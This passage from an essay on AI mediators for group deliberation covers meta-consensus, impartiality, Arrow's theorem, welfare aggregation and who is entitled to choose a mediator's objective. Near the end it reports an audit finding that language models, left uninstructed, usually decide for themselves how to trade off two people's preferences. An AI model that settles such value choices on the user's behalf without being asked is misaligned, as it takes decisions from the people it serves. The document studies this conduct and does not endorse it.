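The political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed meta-consensus as a goal between consensus and open conflict. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes it as a shared understanding of how the relevant considerations relate to people's preferences. With this understanding, people may still disagree sharply about what to do, but they know why they disagree.

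*Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) describes the three types of meta-consensus. In the voting-age debate, normative meta-consensus would mean both sides accept fairness to the young and maturity of judgement as legitimate values, even if they rank them differently. Epistemic meta-consensus would mean they accept the same beliefs as credible and relevant, for instance about whether voting from a younger age forms a habit. Preference meta-consensus would mean they agree on which options are acceptable, such as lowering the age for all elections, lowering it for local ones only or leaving it at 18.

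Tessler and colleagues use "meta-consensus" differently, to mean that participants accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair. People can accept an outcome in this way without understanding each other's reasons at all, or understand those reasons perfectly and still think the process was rigged.

Researchers measure meta-consensus in Dryzek and Niemeyer's sense with the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants fill in a survey before and after a discussion, rating a list of considerations and ranking policy options. For each pair of people, the index compares how similar their ratings of the considerations are with how similar their policy rankings are. If $q$ and $r$ are these two correlations, the group does well when the gap $|q-r|$ is small on average. The following pairs are invented:

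| Pair | Considerations ($q$) | Policies ($r$) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Disagree on both | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Similar reasons, opposed policies | 0.7 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| Different reasons, similar policies | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

This measure rewards consistency between reasons and conclusions rather than agreement, so two people who disagree about everything score as well as two who agree about everything. The measure suits a deliberative democrat who cares about the quality of reasoning.

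But the last row shows that the index isn't neutral either. The Catholic and the atheist who support freedom of conscience for different reasons fit Rawls's model of a stable and just society, yet the index could give them a low score. It would also give a perfect score to two hostile camps with opposite values and opposite policies. The score also depends on a list of considerations that someone has to write, and a reason missing from that list cannot affect it. Researchers usually draw the list from interviews and media coverage, and Flechtner used a language model to generate one from news articles for a Swiss citizens' assembly on health costs.

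The index would be an awkward objective for a mediator because it scores a group of people, not a text. To optimise it, the mediator would have to predict how each possible statement would change the way people connect their reasons to their conclusions, then choose the statement with the best effect. Critics who worry about a machine that nudges people towards agreement have little reason to prefer one that nudges them towards consistency. Using the index only to evaluate a discussion afterwards avoids this problem.

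### What the alternatives assume

Meta-consensus gives the losing side a reason to accept a decision, because the winners recognised the losers' values as legitimate and both sides regarded the chosen option as one that a reasonable community could adopt. Like majority rule, this is a theory of legitimacy, but it fails in some of the cases where people most need one. Many opponents of abortion do not regard legal abortion as an acceptable option, and many supporters of legal abortion think the same about a ban. A mediator that required agreement on the acceptable options would have to leave out one side's position or report that the group had no meta-consensus.

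Agonists prefer open disagreement to consensus because it keeps the losers visible as opponents who can fight again. This matters a good deal when there will be another vote, but much less to a family facing deportation under the decision, or to people whom an existing law harms while the argument continues. Agonism also needs some agreement, since Mouffe expects adversaries to share a commitment to liberty and equality even as they dispute what these require. Somebody must decide which groups meet that condition before a mediator can map them as legitimate adversaries.

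Some groups also need a common text. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders wanted to present joint demands to world leaders, and even a careful map of their differences would not have given them any. Their ceasefire demand was useful because people on all sides were prepared to sign it. A citizens' assembly preparing for a vote does not need prior agreement, because the vote will settle the matter. An accurate account of the disagreement would probably help its members more than a paragraph they can all accept.

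## Can any objective be impartial?

A designer who replaces agreement with another goal still commits to one view of legitimacy. Yet people expect a mediator not to take sides, and Tessler and colleagues report that people rated the Habermas Machine's statements as more impartial than those of human mediators. These ratings describe how a text reads, but a biased rule for selecting statements can still pick one that reads as fair, so the rule needs separate tests.

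### Four meanings of impartiality

The simplest test is May's condition of anonymity, or equal treatment of persons, which requires that exchanging two people's opinions not change the result. Averages and ranked elections pass. Bridging can fail when an organiser assigns people to groups by party or religion. In the ten-person example, suppose a1 exchanges approvals with b3, and a2 with b2, while everyone stays in their original cluster. Each statement keeps the same total, but P's lowest share rises from 25% to 67% while Q's stays at 50%, so P now wins. Polis derives the clusters from the votes, so people who exchange votes also exchange clusters, and the rule is anonymous.

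The procedure around an anonymous rule can break anonymity too. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten clusters. If every stage followed its majority, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000, could decide the result. With random seating, they would almost certainly lose. A machine that looks for compromises should produce less extreme reversals, but the seating plan could still affect the result.

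Neutrality between statements extends another of May's conditions to many options, so that if two statements trade places in everyone's ranking, they should trade places in the result. Sen (1999), in his Nobel lecture in economics, called this "a somewhat flattering name" for a restriction on information, because a neutral rule uses no information about what the options are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) illustrates the problem with a case in which Paul wants some of Peter's money and Peter wants to keep it. Under a strong form of neutrality, the group must judge the transfer the same way whether Paul is starving or already rich, since the preferences are the same in both cases. Courts deliberately depart from neutrality by presuming defendants innocent. A mediator also departs from it by refusing to publish a call to deny immigrants fair trials, and few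 people would fault it for that.

The other two tests come from political philosophy. Gaus, in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguishes limits on the reasons that may justify a policy from "consequential neutrality", which concerns the policy's effects. The first, neutrality of justification, excludes reasons that depend on a disputed idea of the good, such as the idea that a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the person's preferences. Because this test applies to the argument for a formula rather than to the formula itself, a utilitarian's case for counting approvals fails, while a case for the same count based on giving everyone an equal say may pass.

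Neutrality of effect requires a rule to leave competing views with the same prospects. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that John Rawls thought this impossible for a state, because institutions such as schools inevitably shape the social climate in favor of some views.

| Objective | Equal treatment of persons | Neutrality between statements | Neutral justification | Neutral effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
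| Endorsement | Yes | Yes | Doubtful for the average; arguable for a ranked election, through equal respect | No: favours large groups and often the centre |
| Bridging | Yes if clusters come from votes; not if an organiser assigns them | Yes, unless a threshold protects the status quo | Doubtful if groups have claims of their own; arguable if agreement is evidence | No: favours uncontroversial statements |
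| Proportional coverage | Yes | Yes with a fixed number of places; no with a word limit, because longer statements need more supporters | Arguable, through equal representation | No: favours groups large enough for a place |
| Proportional veto | Yes | Only if all statements have equal weight | Arguable, through equal shares of blocking power | No: favours compromises over majority favourites |

The first two columns assume that the reward model predicts everyone equally well, and the second covers only the statements in the pool.

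### What Arrow's theorem proves

People often cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, first published in the early 1950s, as proof that no fair voting rule exists. Arrow asked which rules can turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
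- Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: individual preferences affect the group's order of two options only through how each person orders those two.

With more than two options, no rule meets all five.

A weaker result has a much shorter proof and shows the source of the problem. It assumes three people and replaces non-dictatorship with two stronger conditions, anonymity and neutrality between statements. Together with independence, these require the rule to treat every two-to-one split the same way, whoever is in the majority and whichever two statements they are comparing.

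Suppose the three people rank statements K, L and M as KLM, LMK and MKL. Two of them prefer K to L, two prefer L to M, and two prefer M to K. Letting the larger side always prevail produces a cycle, and letting the smaller side always prevail produces the reverse cycle, so the rule must treat every two-to-one split as a tie.

Now suppose the rankings are KLM, KML and LKM. The group splits two to one between K and L, so they tie, and L and M tie for the same reason. In a consistent ranking, K must also tie with M. But all three people prefer K to M, so this tie violates weak Pareto. Arrow's own theorem is harder to prove because it assumes only that there is no dictator.

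The theorem shows that five attractive conditions, which Arrow described as "value judgments", cannot all be met at once. It does not show that every rule is biased or that all rules are equally bad. A designer can keep four of the conditions and defend giving up the fifth.

The Habermas Machine's Schulze method does not satisfy independence. In the nine-person example from the discussion of the method, K wins although five people prefer M to K. If everyone moved L to the bottom of their ranking and kept K and M in the same order, M would win. Whether this is a defect depends on whether L is irrelevant. The political theorist Gerry Mackie points out that Ralph Nader was on the ballot in the 2000 US presidential election, so voters' opinions of Nader could reasonably affect how the group ranks George W. Bush and Al Gore. This defence of the method is weaker for a mediator, where L may be in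 the pool only because a language model happened to write it. The method's resistance to clones solves part of this problem, but a new statement that isn't a near-copy can still change which of the others wins.

Sen notes that an impossibility similar to the theorem's holds even without requiring the group's choices to be consistent with one another. So the fact that a mediator needs only a winner, not a full ranking, does not by itself avoid this kind of impossibility.

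A more promising escape is to give up unrestricted domain. Suppose the candidates propose speed limits of 20, 30 and 40 miles per hour, and each person likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of people, majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, and the median person's favourite wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that experimental evidence from deliberative polls is consistent with the idea that discussion moves preferences towards this pattern. The effect may be weaker when participants never talk to one another.

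The escape also has a political drawback, because it systematically favours the centre. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that moderate views are political positions too, so there is no neutral point between left and right.

### Comparing how strongly people feel

Arrow's conditions apply to rankings, which leave out strength of feeling, because Arrow thought that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's had no meaning. Sen showed that the impossibility remains even if a mediator knows how strongly each person prefers one statement to another on that person's own scale. It disappears only when the mediator can compare satisfaction between people.

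Different objectives need different comparisons. Suppose two people give these scores to statements H and J:

| Scores | H | J | Highest sum | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 2 and 6 | 3 and 4 | H (8 to 7) | J (3 to 2) |
| First person's scores raised by 3 | 5 and 6 | 6 and 4 | H (11 to 10) | H (5 to 4) |
| Same scale with new spacing: 2, 3, 4, 6 become 2, 5, 6, 7 | 2 and 7 | 5 and 6 | J (11 to 9) | J (5 to 2) |

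Raising all of one person's scores by the same amount can change which option has the highest minimum but not which has the highest sum, as in the discussion of endorsement. Respacing both people's scores in the same way, without changing their order, can change the winner on the sum but not on the minimum. A designer who maximises the sum has to assume that a point is worth the same to everyone. Maximising the minimum requires the assumption that equal scores mean equal satisfaction, but the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter.

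Sen replies to sceptics that rough comparisons are often enough. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even though we cannot measure anyone's happiness exactly. The same reasoning applies to the earlier choice between F and G, where choosing G costs three people one point each and gains two people six points each. G has the higher total as long as a point for each of the two gainers is worth more than a quarter of a point for each of the other three. A mediator could report this threshold without settling exactly how one person's points compare with another's.

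This makes the factual part of the problem manageable, but using the comparison still requires a value judgement. Sen asks what we should compare between people, and possible answers include happiness, satisfied preferences and resources. Someone who has come to care intensely about a small matter will look badly off on one measure and comfortable on another. Even when we know that one person feels more strongly, we need a moral premise to conclude that their opinion should count for more.

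Better information doesn't settle the choice of rule either. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers assumed that both levels of welfare and differences in welfare can be compared between people, and imposed anonymity, Arrow-style conditions and a modest equity requirement that the best-off person should not always get their way. Only two kinds of rule meet these conditions. One is utilitarian, except possibly in how it breaks ties. The other, leximin, puts the worst-off person first and breaks ties by the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. These are the two ends of the welfare family that Bakker and colleagues used. The rules in between also need a meaningful zero, which an agreement scale lacks. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, likewise concludes that even with comparable levels and differences, workable rules must ignore a range of distributional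 issues.

### The case that no objective is neutral

The argument against neutrality can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. When people disagree, reasonable rules sometimes choose different statements from the same opinions.
2. Any rule then helps some views more than another reasonable rule would have, and there is no neutral result to measure this against.
3. Equal treatment of persons and of statements does not single out one rule.
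4. The designer therefore needs a further reason, and every such reason relies on a value that somebody rejects.
5. So no objective is neutral in all four senses.

The ten-person example establishes the first premise, which requires only that rules sometimes differ. The 2022 null result suggests they may differ less often in practice than in theory.

On the second premise, Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger, so even publishing nothing would not be neutral. This is plausible when a consultation was the weaker side's main chance to be heard. But the premise also makes the conclusion less damaging. No fair election leaves all parties with equal prospects, and nobody thinks it should. Failing to be neutral in effect is a serious objection only when someone can explain why a particular effect is unfair.

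The third premise holds. Averaging, the Schulze method and a proportional veto with equally weighted statements all treat people and statements equally, but they can choose different winners. Picking a statement at random also treats both equally.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Neutrality of justification excludes disputed ideas about how to live, but allows principles about what people owe one another. A designer can defend majority rule on the ground that it gives everyone an equal say, without claiming that political participation makes life better. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* notes that this defence depends on separating the right from the good. A principle of neutrality that rests on equality or autonomy cannot be neutral about those values, and critics suspect that such principles favour individuality as a way of life.

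The suspicion has some merit for mediators. A community that makes decisions through families or clans may not regard one score per person as neutral. A designer can't avoid the issue by treating both persons and groups equally, because equal weight for groups gives each member of a smaller group more influence.

The argument therefore proves its conclusion, but mainly because no objective can be neutral in its effects. It does not show that every objective depends on a disputed idea of the good life. A designer can still aim to treat people equally, treat the available statements equally and offer a justification that most participants could share.

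### Partial without being arbitrary

A rule can be both neutral and arbitrary, as Estlund's example of a coin flip shows. The losing side needs a good reason for the rule, and some rules that are not neutral have one. For example, a ban on statements that insult a minority is not neutral between statements, but the reasons for it are easy to give.

Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways for chatbots to approximate it. For a single answer, a chatbot can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable viewpoints or label its answer as biased. A developer can also design a whole system to give the same answers to different kinds of user, adapt it to each user's politics, or disclose its bias. The last way is to have many systems with different leanings. All eight have drawbacks. For example, refusing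 is safe but unhelpful, and presenting every reasonable view requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable.

Some of these methods suit mediators better than others. Giving the same answer to different kinds of user resembles anonymity, and a developer could test it by rewriting an opinion in another dialect and checking whether the group statement changes. Labelling is also easy, because a mediator can display its objective beside the winning statement. Adapting to each user's politics makes little sense when the whole group receives one text. *Embracing Contradiction* reports that Fisher and colleagues also evaluated nine language models on 7,314 political queries and found measurable trade-offs between usefulness, safety, fairness and users' freedom to choose. This is evidence that a developer can compare how neutral single answers are. A group statement needs a different test,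 because it also has to be fair to the people whose opinions went into it.

### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a standard of impartiality that does not require neutrality. Under this standard, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To apply it, we compare the strongest objection that any one person has to a principle with the objections to the alternatives, and we may not add up different people's objections.

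That restriction affects the earlier choice between a statement with scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 and a statement that everyone scores 5. The fifth person loses four points if the first statement wins, and each of the other four loses two points if the second wins. When objections are compared one at a time, the fifth person's is the largest, so the second statement wins. A utilitarian would choose the first, because the four smaller losses add up to eight points.

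But Scanlon's standard applies to principles that people live under, not to a single outcome. Someone who loses badly under a rule today may gain from it tomorrow, so averaging could pass the test if its losses fall on different people over time. If they always fall on the same four people out of ten, those four have a strong objection. The standard also requires a judgement about which objections are reasonable, and endorsement scores don't provide one. So Scanlon's test is most useful for excluding rules, and several may remain.

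### Behind a veil of ignorance

Another way to model impartiality is to ask which rule people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked this question but reached different answers.

In work from the 1950s, Harsanyi imagined a chooser with an equal chance of being each member of society. A rational chooser maximises expected utility, and with $n$ people that is

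$$\frac{1}{n}u_1+\frac{1}{n}u_2+\dots+\frac{1}{n}u_n,$$

which is the average. In the five-person case the chooser compares an expected score of 5.8 with a certain 5 and takes the gamble.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls denied that the parties behind the veil can assign such probabilities. They know that they must live with the result permanently, that some outcomes would be intolerable, and that securing a decent minimum matters much more than gains above it. Rawls thought it rational under those conditions to choose the arrangement whose worst position is better than the worst position in any other. Applied to scores, this reasoning selects the statement that everyone gives a 5.

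Rawls's conditions rarely hold for a mediator. Organisers can often estimate how many people hold each opinion, and few people would find a disagreeable paragraph intolerable. Harsanyi's gamble therefore seems more reasonable for a statement that only opens a discussion. The case for Rawls's approach is stronger if the statement will shape a law about someone's right to remain in the country.

Harsanyi's argument also has a difficulty, because its utilities are supposed to reflect how people choose between risky prospects, while an agreement score only records what they think of a text. A cautious person can rationally prefer a certain 5 to a gamble with a four-in-five chance of a 7 and a one-in-five chance of a 1, even though the gamble has a higher average score.

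Economists have a standard measure of that caution, the coefficient of constant relative risk aversion, which corresponds to $\alpha$ in the welfare family. The group score $W_\alpha$ equals the certain score that a chooser with risk aversion $\alpha$ would accept in exchange for an equal chance of receiving each person's score. The switch at $\alpha\approx 0.81$ is the degree of caution at which the chooser moves from the riskier option to the safer one. This gives $\alpha$ a clear meaning, but people differ in how cautious they are, and the answer still depends on how the scale is numbered.

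Uncertainty can also support majority rule. According to the Rae–Taylor theorem, majority rule gives each person the highest expected utility when there are two options, each person is equally likely to prefer either, and the stakes are equal. If stakes differ, weighting votes by each person's stake produces higher total utility. The veil prevents people from favouring themselves, but whether it supports an average, a minimum or a majority count depends on what the chooser knows and how the chooser regards risk.

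### Is a fair procedure enough?

Proceduralists can accept that the arguments so far are compatible with several rules, because they hold that a result can be legitimate even if another fair process would have produced a different one.

David Estlund and Fabienne Peter disagree about what the process has to achieve. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund requires a procedure that is acceptable to all qualified points of view and tends to reach correct decisions more often than chance, which a coin flip does not. In *Democratic Legitimacy* (2009), Peter defends a purer proceduralism that needs no independent standard of correctness. On her view, legitimacy depends on whether people can take part in the inquiry as equals.

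Estlund's requirement is hard to apply to a mediator because it is unclear what would make one statement on the voting age more correct than another. When a question does have a correct answer, the best-known argument that voting finds it is Condorcet's jury theorem. If five people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority is right 68% of the time, and that chance approaches 100% as the group grows. A simulated election weakens the independence assumption because one reward model predicts all the votes, so an error in how it interprets a statement may affect many of them in the same way.

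Peter's version fits political questions better, and a designer can meet its demands. Participants would need to know the rule, understand roughly how it works and be able to challenge it. The critique round gives them some influence over the text but none over the objective.

Organisers can also make an objective more impartial by announcing it before anyone submits an opinion. They then cannot pick it to suit a statement they like, and the losing side knows this. The protection is incomplete when everyone can foresee who will lose. For example, announcing majority rule in advance does little for a minority that has lost the last ten votes.

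### The objective as a transparent lever

Tessler and colleagues accept that people have different ideas of fairness. They present the aggregation rule as "a transparent lever" for controlling how a mediator represents and weighs perspectives. A designer can in principle adjust it to fit different notions of fairness, for example by amplifying minority voices. They leave open which principles a democracy needs.

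The explicit rule is an advantage over the hidden vote that Halpern and colleagues describe in pooled training, because a group that dislikes the Schulze method can replace it and rerun the election with the same predicted rankings.

The position is weaker as an answer to the problem of impartiality. Someone still has to choose the setting, even if it is visible, and being able to change it gives the losing side no reason to accept the one in use. Changing the setting also has limited effect. Once the machine has converted scores into rankings, no voting rule can recover how strongly people feel. To cover groups proportionally, the machine would have to return several statements and choose them as a set, because the few highest-ranked ones may all represent the same people.

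It's also uncertain how much the choice of voting rule matters. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement of the 2024 machine's statements. That comparison shows the value of selecting among candidate statements, but not that another voting rule would have selected differently. The critique round gave minorities extra weight without a change of rule, so a designer who wanted to help them might achieve more by changing the procedure than by changing the rule.

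Tessler and colleagues also suggest showing participants the reward model's predictions during a deliberation, so that people can correct wrong ones. This would do more for equal treatment than publishing the formula, because participants can easily spot a mistaken prediction about their own opinion, but few will want to trace the Schulze method's paths through 16 candidates.

### Showing several results side by side

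If no single objective is impartial, a mediator could report what several of them select. In the ten-person example, it would publish P as the statement with the most approvals, Q as the one with the most even support across the two clusters, and P and R as the pair that gives everyone at least one statement they approve. Readers would see that the group has no single winner, which any one result would hide. When all the objectives select the same statement, the report is shorter and more persuasive, because the losing side cannot blame the choice of objective.

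For the welfare family, a mediator could report one number instead of a long list. It could report that the first statement wins for any $\alpha$ below 0.81 and the second wins above it, and explain how it numbered the scale. Readers could then see that the first statement wins if they care a little about the least satisfied person, and the second if they care a lot.

Presenting results side by side has drawbacks similar to those Fisher and colleagues find when a chatbot presents many viewpoints. The output gets longer, and readers may assume the results are equally well supported. A politician can also quote whichever result is convenient, as with a slate.

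Somebody must still choose which objectives to include, and that choice can also create bias. When the analyst splits cluster a in two, bridging selects P instead of Q. If a report showed the results for total approvals, bridging with three clusters, and bridging with four other clusters that also favoured P, then P would appear three times and look like the winner on every reasonable view. An organiser can reduce this risk by including objectives based on different theories of legitimacy and by inviting participants to add one before the results are known. A group that needs a single text will still have to pick one of the results.

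## Who is entitled to choose the objective?

Even if several objectives could be justified to most participants, somebody has to pick one before a mediator can select a statement. A good argument for a rule does not give a person the right to impose it. A consultant may know the fairest way for a residents' association to vote and still have no authority to make the association adopt it.

### Who has chosen so far

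The builders of the best-known systems chose the objectives. DeepMind's researchers chose theirs because they doubted that strength of preference could be compared between people, and the Computational Democracy Project chose its own because it wanted to protect small, united groups. Tessler and colleagues say that who should train and deploy a system like the Habermas Machine is still an open question.

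For the 2023 project on Remesh, Konya and colleagues took their idea of common ground from peace negotiations, where points that all sides accept often form the basis for harder compromises. They mention that they could have used other bridging measures, including the one in Polis. The facilitators also decided which issue the policy would address and which public it should represent, and they picked by hand which machine-written clauses went into the first draft.

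The history of Community Notes is the best documented. *The Making of Community Notes*, by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, describes a team of fewer than ten people when the pilot began in 2021. The team started with the 84% rule, then built several alternatives, including variants of PageRank, the method behind Google's early search results. They compared these on real ratings and simulated attacks, and bridging did best. Academics advised the team, and users had some influence too. Contributors disliked having their names attached to corrections of famous people's posts, so the team made contributors anonymous.

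These tests were a sensible way to choose an algorithm, but the team had set the goal from the beginning. It wanted notes that people across the political spectrum would find helpful. Coleman asks whether there is any point in displaying a correct note that won't inform people. Someone who thinks a platform should correct falsehoods whether or not partisans welcome the correction would have run different tests and perhaps chosen a different algorithm.

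### Developers and public authorities

Developers can claim that their expertise entitles them to choose the objective. Few participants in a consultation will know that near-copies of a statement can distort some voting rules, or that one person can control the outcome by exaggerating when the rule maximizes the lowest score. Developers can also see how a rule behaves across hundreds of groups, while each group sees only its own result.

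But this expertise is about what a rule will do, and a developer's opinion on how much protection a dissenter deserves counts for no more than a participant's. Developers also have their own interests. Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, argues that platforms cannot be fully trusted to decide what their ranking systems reward, because they want profit and attention and have political allies to protect. He notes that, according to leaked Facebook documents, the company's public policy team commonly vetoed launches that would hurt politically sensitive actors. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, compares leaving such design decisions to private firms with privatising electoral infrastructure.

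A public authority that commissions a mediator has a mandate, which developers lack. An elected council may decide how to consult residents, just as it decides the format of a public hearing, and voters can remove it if they dislike its choice. This is a good argument for letting the council choose the objective when the consultation only advises it, but a much weaker one when residents hope to use the consultation to hold the council to account. A council that wants a new road could count total approvals if the road's supporters are the larger group. If supporters are the smaller group and would be content with no statement at all, it could use bridging with a high threshold instead. Ovadya makes a similar comparison with campaign finance, arguing that people who don't trust incumbents to regulate money in politics shouldn't trust them to regulate attention either.

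Many authorities also lack the staff to make the choice. Weinberg describes a familiar pattern in which an institution writes a loose specification, a vendor interprets it freely, and nobody uses the right to audit the result. The vendor then makes the decision, although the authority formally holds the mandate. Weinberg recommends more technical staff, publicly governed software and certification. A tool would be disqualified if it protected dissenting and rare views less well than human summarisers do.

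Certification would help, but it would also determine part of the objective. Weinberg gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which raise concerns about an immigrant neighbourhood. A standard that guaranteed those 200 people a mention would go well beyond proportional coverage, which entitles only groups of at least 2,000 to representation on a slate of five statements. The standard may be right, but the people who write it would be choosing an objective for everybody, and they need some entitlement to do so.

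### Participants and everyone affected

Participants have the most direct claim to choose the objective, since consent gives people a reason to accept a result even when they dislike it. Tessler and colleagues apply this idea to negotiations over a shared text, such as an international agreement, where the parties would have to agree to use AI before starting. If their agreement is required for using the AI, it would be odd not to require it for the rule the AI uses to choose the text.

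Consent works best for a small group whose members can refuse to take part. In a larger group, some people will oppose the chosen rule, and being outvoted on the rule is no more a form of consent than being outvoted on the statement. Lack of technical knowledge is a lesser problem. The Zurich students who compared two ways of dividing a budget could judge them after a short explanation.

People who don't take part in a deliberation can also have a stake in it. In a consultation about the voting age, 15-year-olds may have the most to gain or lose, but an organiser who invites only registered voters will exclude them. Tessler and colleagues point out that a deliberation can affect far more people than take part in it, and hope mediators able to handle very large groups will narrow the gap.

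One answer is to give the choice to everyone affected. People who bear the consequences of a decision seem entitled to some say over how it is made, but it is difficult to work out who they are. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that who is affected depends on what the group decides, which in turn depends on who takes part. For example, a town considering a dam affects farmers downstream only if it decides to build. To be safe, an organiser would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for some questions means most of the world. Being affected is therefore a good reason to hear from people outside the group, but it can't determine who should vote.

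### A citizens' assembly

An independent body could choose on behalf of people who cannot all take part. Ovadya calls his version "platform democracy". A platform, a government or a civil society organisation would bring together a representative sample of the affected population. The participants would hear from experts and interested parties, then decide what the platform's ranking system should reward. South Korea has used a similar process for nuclear policy, and France has used one for climate policy. Ovadya wants large platforms to convene such bodies regularly, through neutral third parties.

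Assembly members are qualified mainly because, unlike platforms and politicians, they have no strong vested interest. They also have time to learn what the rules do. Ovadya favours bridging but accepts that an assembly might well reject it.

Whoever convenes the assembly still has a lot of influence, because they select the experts and write the list of options. An assembly that compares bridging with a feed built for engagement will probably prefer bridging, but it might not if the list also included proportional coverage. The millions of people outside the room also have not consented to the assembly's choice. They have a reason to trust it if people like them made it after careful thought, but a weaker one than if they had agreed to it themselves.

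Cost is another limit. Konya and colleagues estimate that a citizens' assembly can take months and cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, while one of their Remesh processes took two weeks and cost about $10,000. Holding an assembly before every school board consultation would make little sense. A standing assembly could instead set default objectives for common kinds of consultation, such as those that advise a council or produce a binding text. Local groups could depart from the defaults if their members agreed.

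Who has the better claim to choose the objective therefore depends on how people will use the statement. If a neighbourhood association wants a statement for its own use, its members should choose, with a developer explaining the options. If a ministry plans to quote the result as the public's view, an independent body has the better claim, because the participants are only a fraction of the public.

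### Twenty years to change a kidney rule

The public has sometimes chosen an objective for an algorithm. Tessler and colleagues begin their paper with the example of how donated kidneys are allocated in the United States. In the early 2000s, by their account, allocation depended on how long patients had waited and how many additional years of life they could expect. Critics asked whether this discriminated against older people, ignored urgent cases and treated some demographic groups unfairly. Public consultations followed, in which everyone affected could comment. The process took many rounds and 20 years, and it produced a formula with ten variables that doctors and patient groups widely praised.

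The kidney case is good evidence that people without technical training can contribute to the design of an objective, even when lives depend on it. But patients and their families could object to actual results because they could see who received a kidney and who was still waiting. Participants in a mediated discussion lack this advantage, since they cannot see which group statement another rule would have selected unless the organiser publishes it.

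The case also shows that consultation can't fully determine the objective. People can tell the designers that urgency matters and that age should not count too heavily, but a formula with ten variables also needs precise weights. These don't follow from a list of concerns, so somebody with authority has to set them.

Delay also had a downside, because patients had to live with the old rule while the discussion went on. A mediator's organiser can move faster, applying two objectives to the same opinions within minutes and showing participants both results. Tessler and colleagues present the kidney case as a reason to want AI in public consultations, since a mediator might shorten the process. But if the consultation is about which objective to use, the mediator summarising people's views already has an objective, which could influence the one they appear to want.

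### When nobody says who decides

Many groups will never discuss the objective. In an August 2026 audit, Du tested what language models do in that situation and whether an explicit instruction changes their behavior. This audit was the source of the joint recommendations described earlier, in which models chose between the highest total rating and the highest minimum.

Du used 2,000 sets of two people's ratings, half computer-generated and half taken from real film ratings. The two rules selected different options in 1,200 of these sets. The three models received every set with each of three instructions, producing 18,000 responses. One instruction asked only for a joint recommendation. Another told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices. The last authorised the model to pick a reasonable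 approach itself.

The table shows how often each model recommended a single option.

| Ratings | Who decides how to combine them | GPT | Claude | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two rules disagree | Not specified | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| The two rules disagree | The model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The two rules disagree | The user | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| The rules agree, but the two people have different favourites | The user | 1.0% | 65.3% | 20.3% |
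| Both people have the same favourite | The user | 100% | 98.5% | 82.8% |

When the user kept the decision and the rules disagreed, the models almost always explained which option each rule would produce and asked which rule to use. They usually still made a recommendation when both people had the same favourite, so they had not simply become unhelpful. Another model coded the responses, and human checks of 270 of them agreed with its coding at least 98.5% of the time.

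One extra instruction was enough to make the models return the choice to the user, which is encouraging for anyone who builds a mediator by prompting a chatbot. But that instruction told them to consult the user, so the near-zero rates show only that the models follow such instructions, not that they would return the choice without being told. The first row suggests that, without the instruction, they usually make the choice themselves.

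Delegating the decision to a model also doesn't determine what it will choose. On the generated ratings, GPT picked the option with the highest total 79.2% of the time when the user delegated the decision, down from 95.5% when nobody had said who should decide. Claude's figure rose from 43.9% to 52.8%, and Qwen's from 59.2% to 81.0%. The delegating prompt also asked for a short explanation, which may account for part of the change. The audit covers only pairs of people with numerical ratings and a single exchange, so models could behave differently with larger groups that argue in words.

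Returning the choice to "the user" is also a problem when the user has a stake in the outcome. In the case described earlier, where the highest total gives C and the highest minimum gives D, Du labels the two people "You" and "Other", so only one of them seems to be talking to the model. That person prefers D, and so has an obvious self-interested reason to endorse the rule that protects the least satisfied. Asking both people would be fairer, but they might disagree about the rule.

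### A vote on the voting rule

If people disagree about the objective, they can vote on it, but that vote needs a rule of its own. They could vote on that rule too, and so on without end.

In the ten-person example, counting approvals selects P, which has seven, and bridging selects Q, which has six. Suppose people care only about the statement they get, so they approve of a rule whenever they approve of the statement it selects. Seven people then approve of counting approvals and six approve of bridging, so counting approvals wins if the group chooses between the rules by counting approvals. Bridging wins if the group chooses by bridging, because support for bridging is at least 50% in each cluster, while support for counting approvals is only 25% in cluster b. Further rounds of voting on how to choose the rule would give the same results, because each person would still favor whichever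 rule leads to a statement they approve of.

This happens with any rule that scores each statement only by who approves of it. A rule gets the same score as the statement it selects. Since that statement has the best score, the rule selects itself. Even terrible rules do this. For example, a rule that selects the statement with the fewest approvals picks R, which has four. When the group uses that rule to choose among the three rules, it selects itself because its statement has the fewest approvals. Six of the ten people are then left with a statement they do not approve of.

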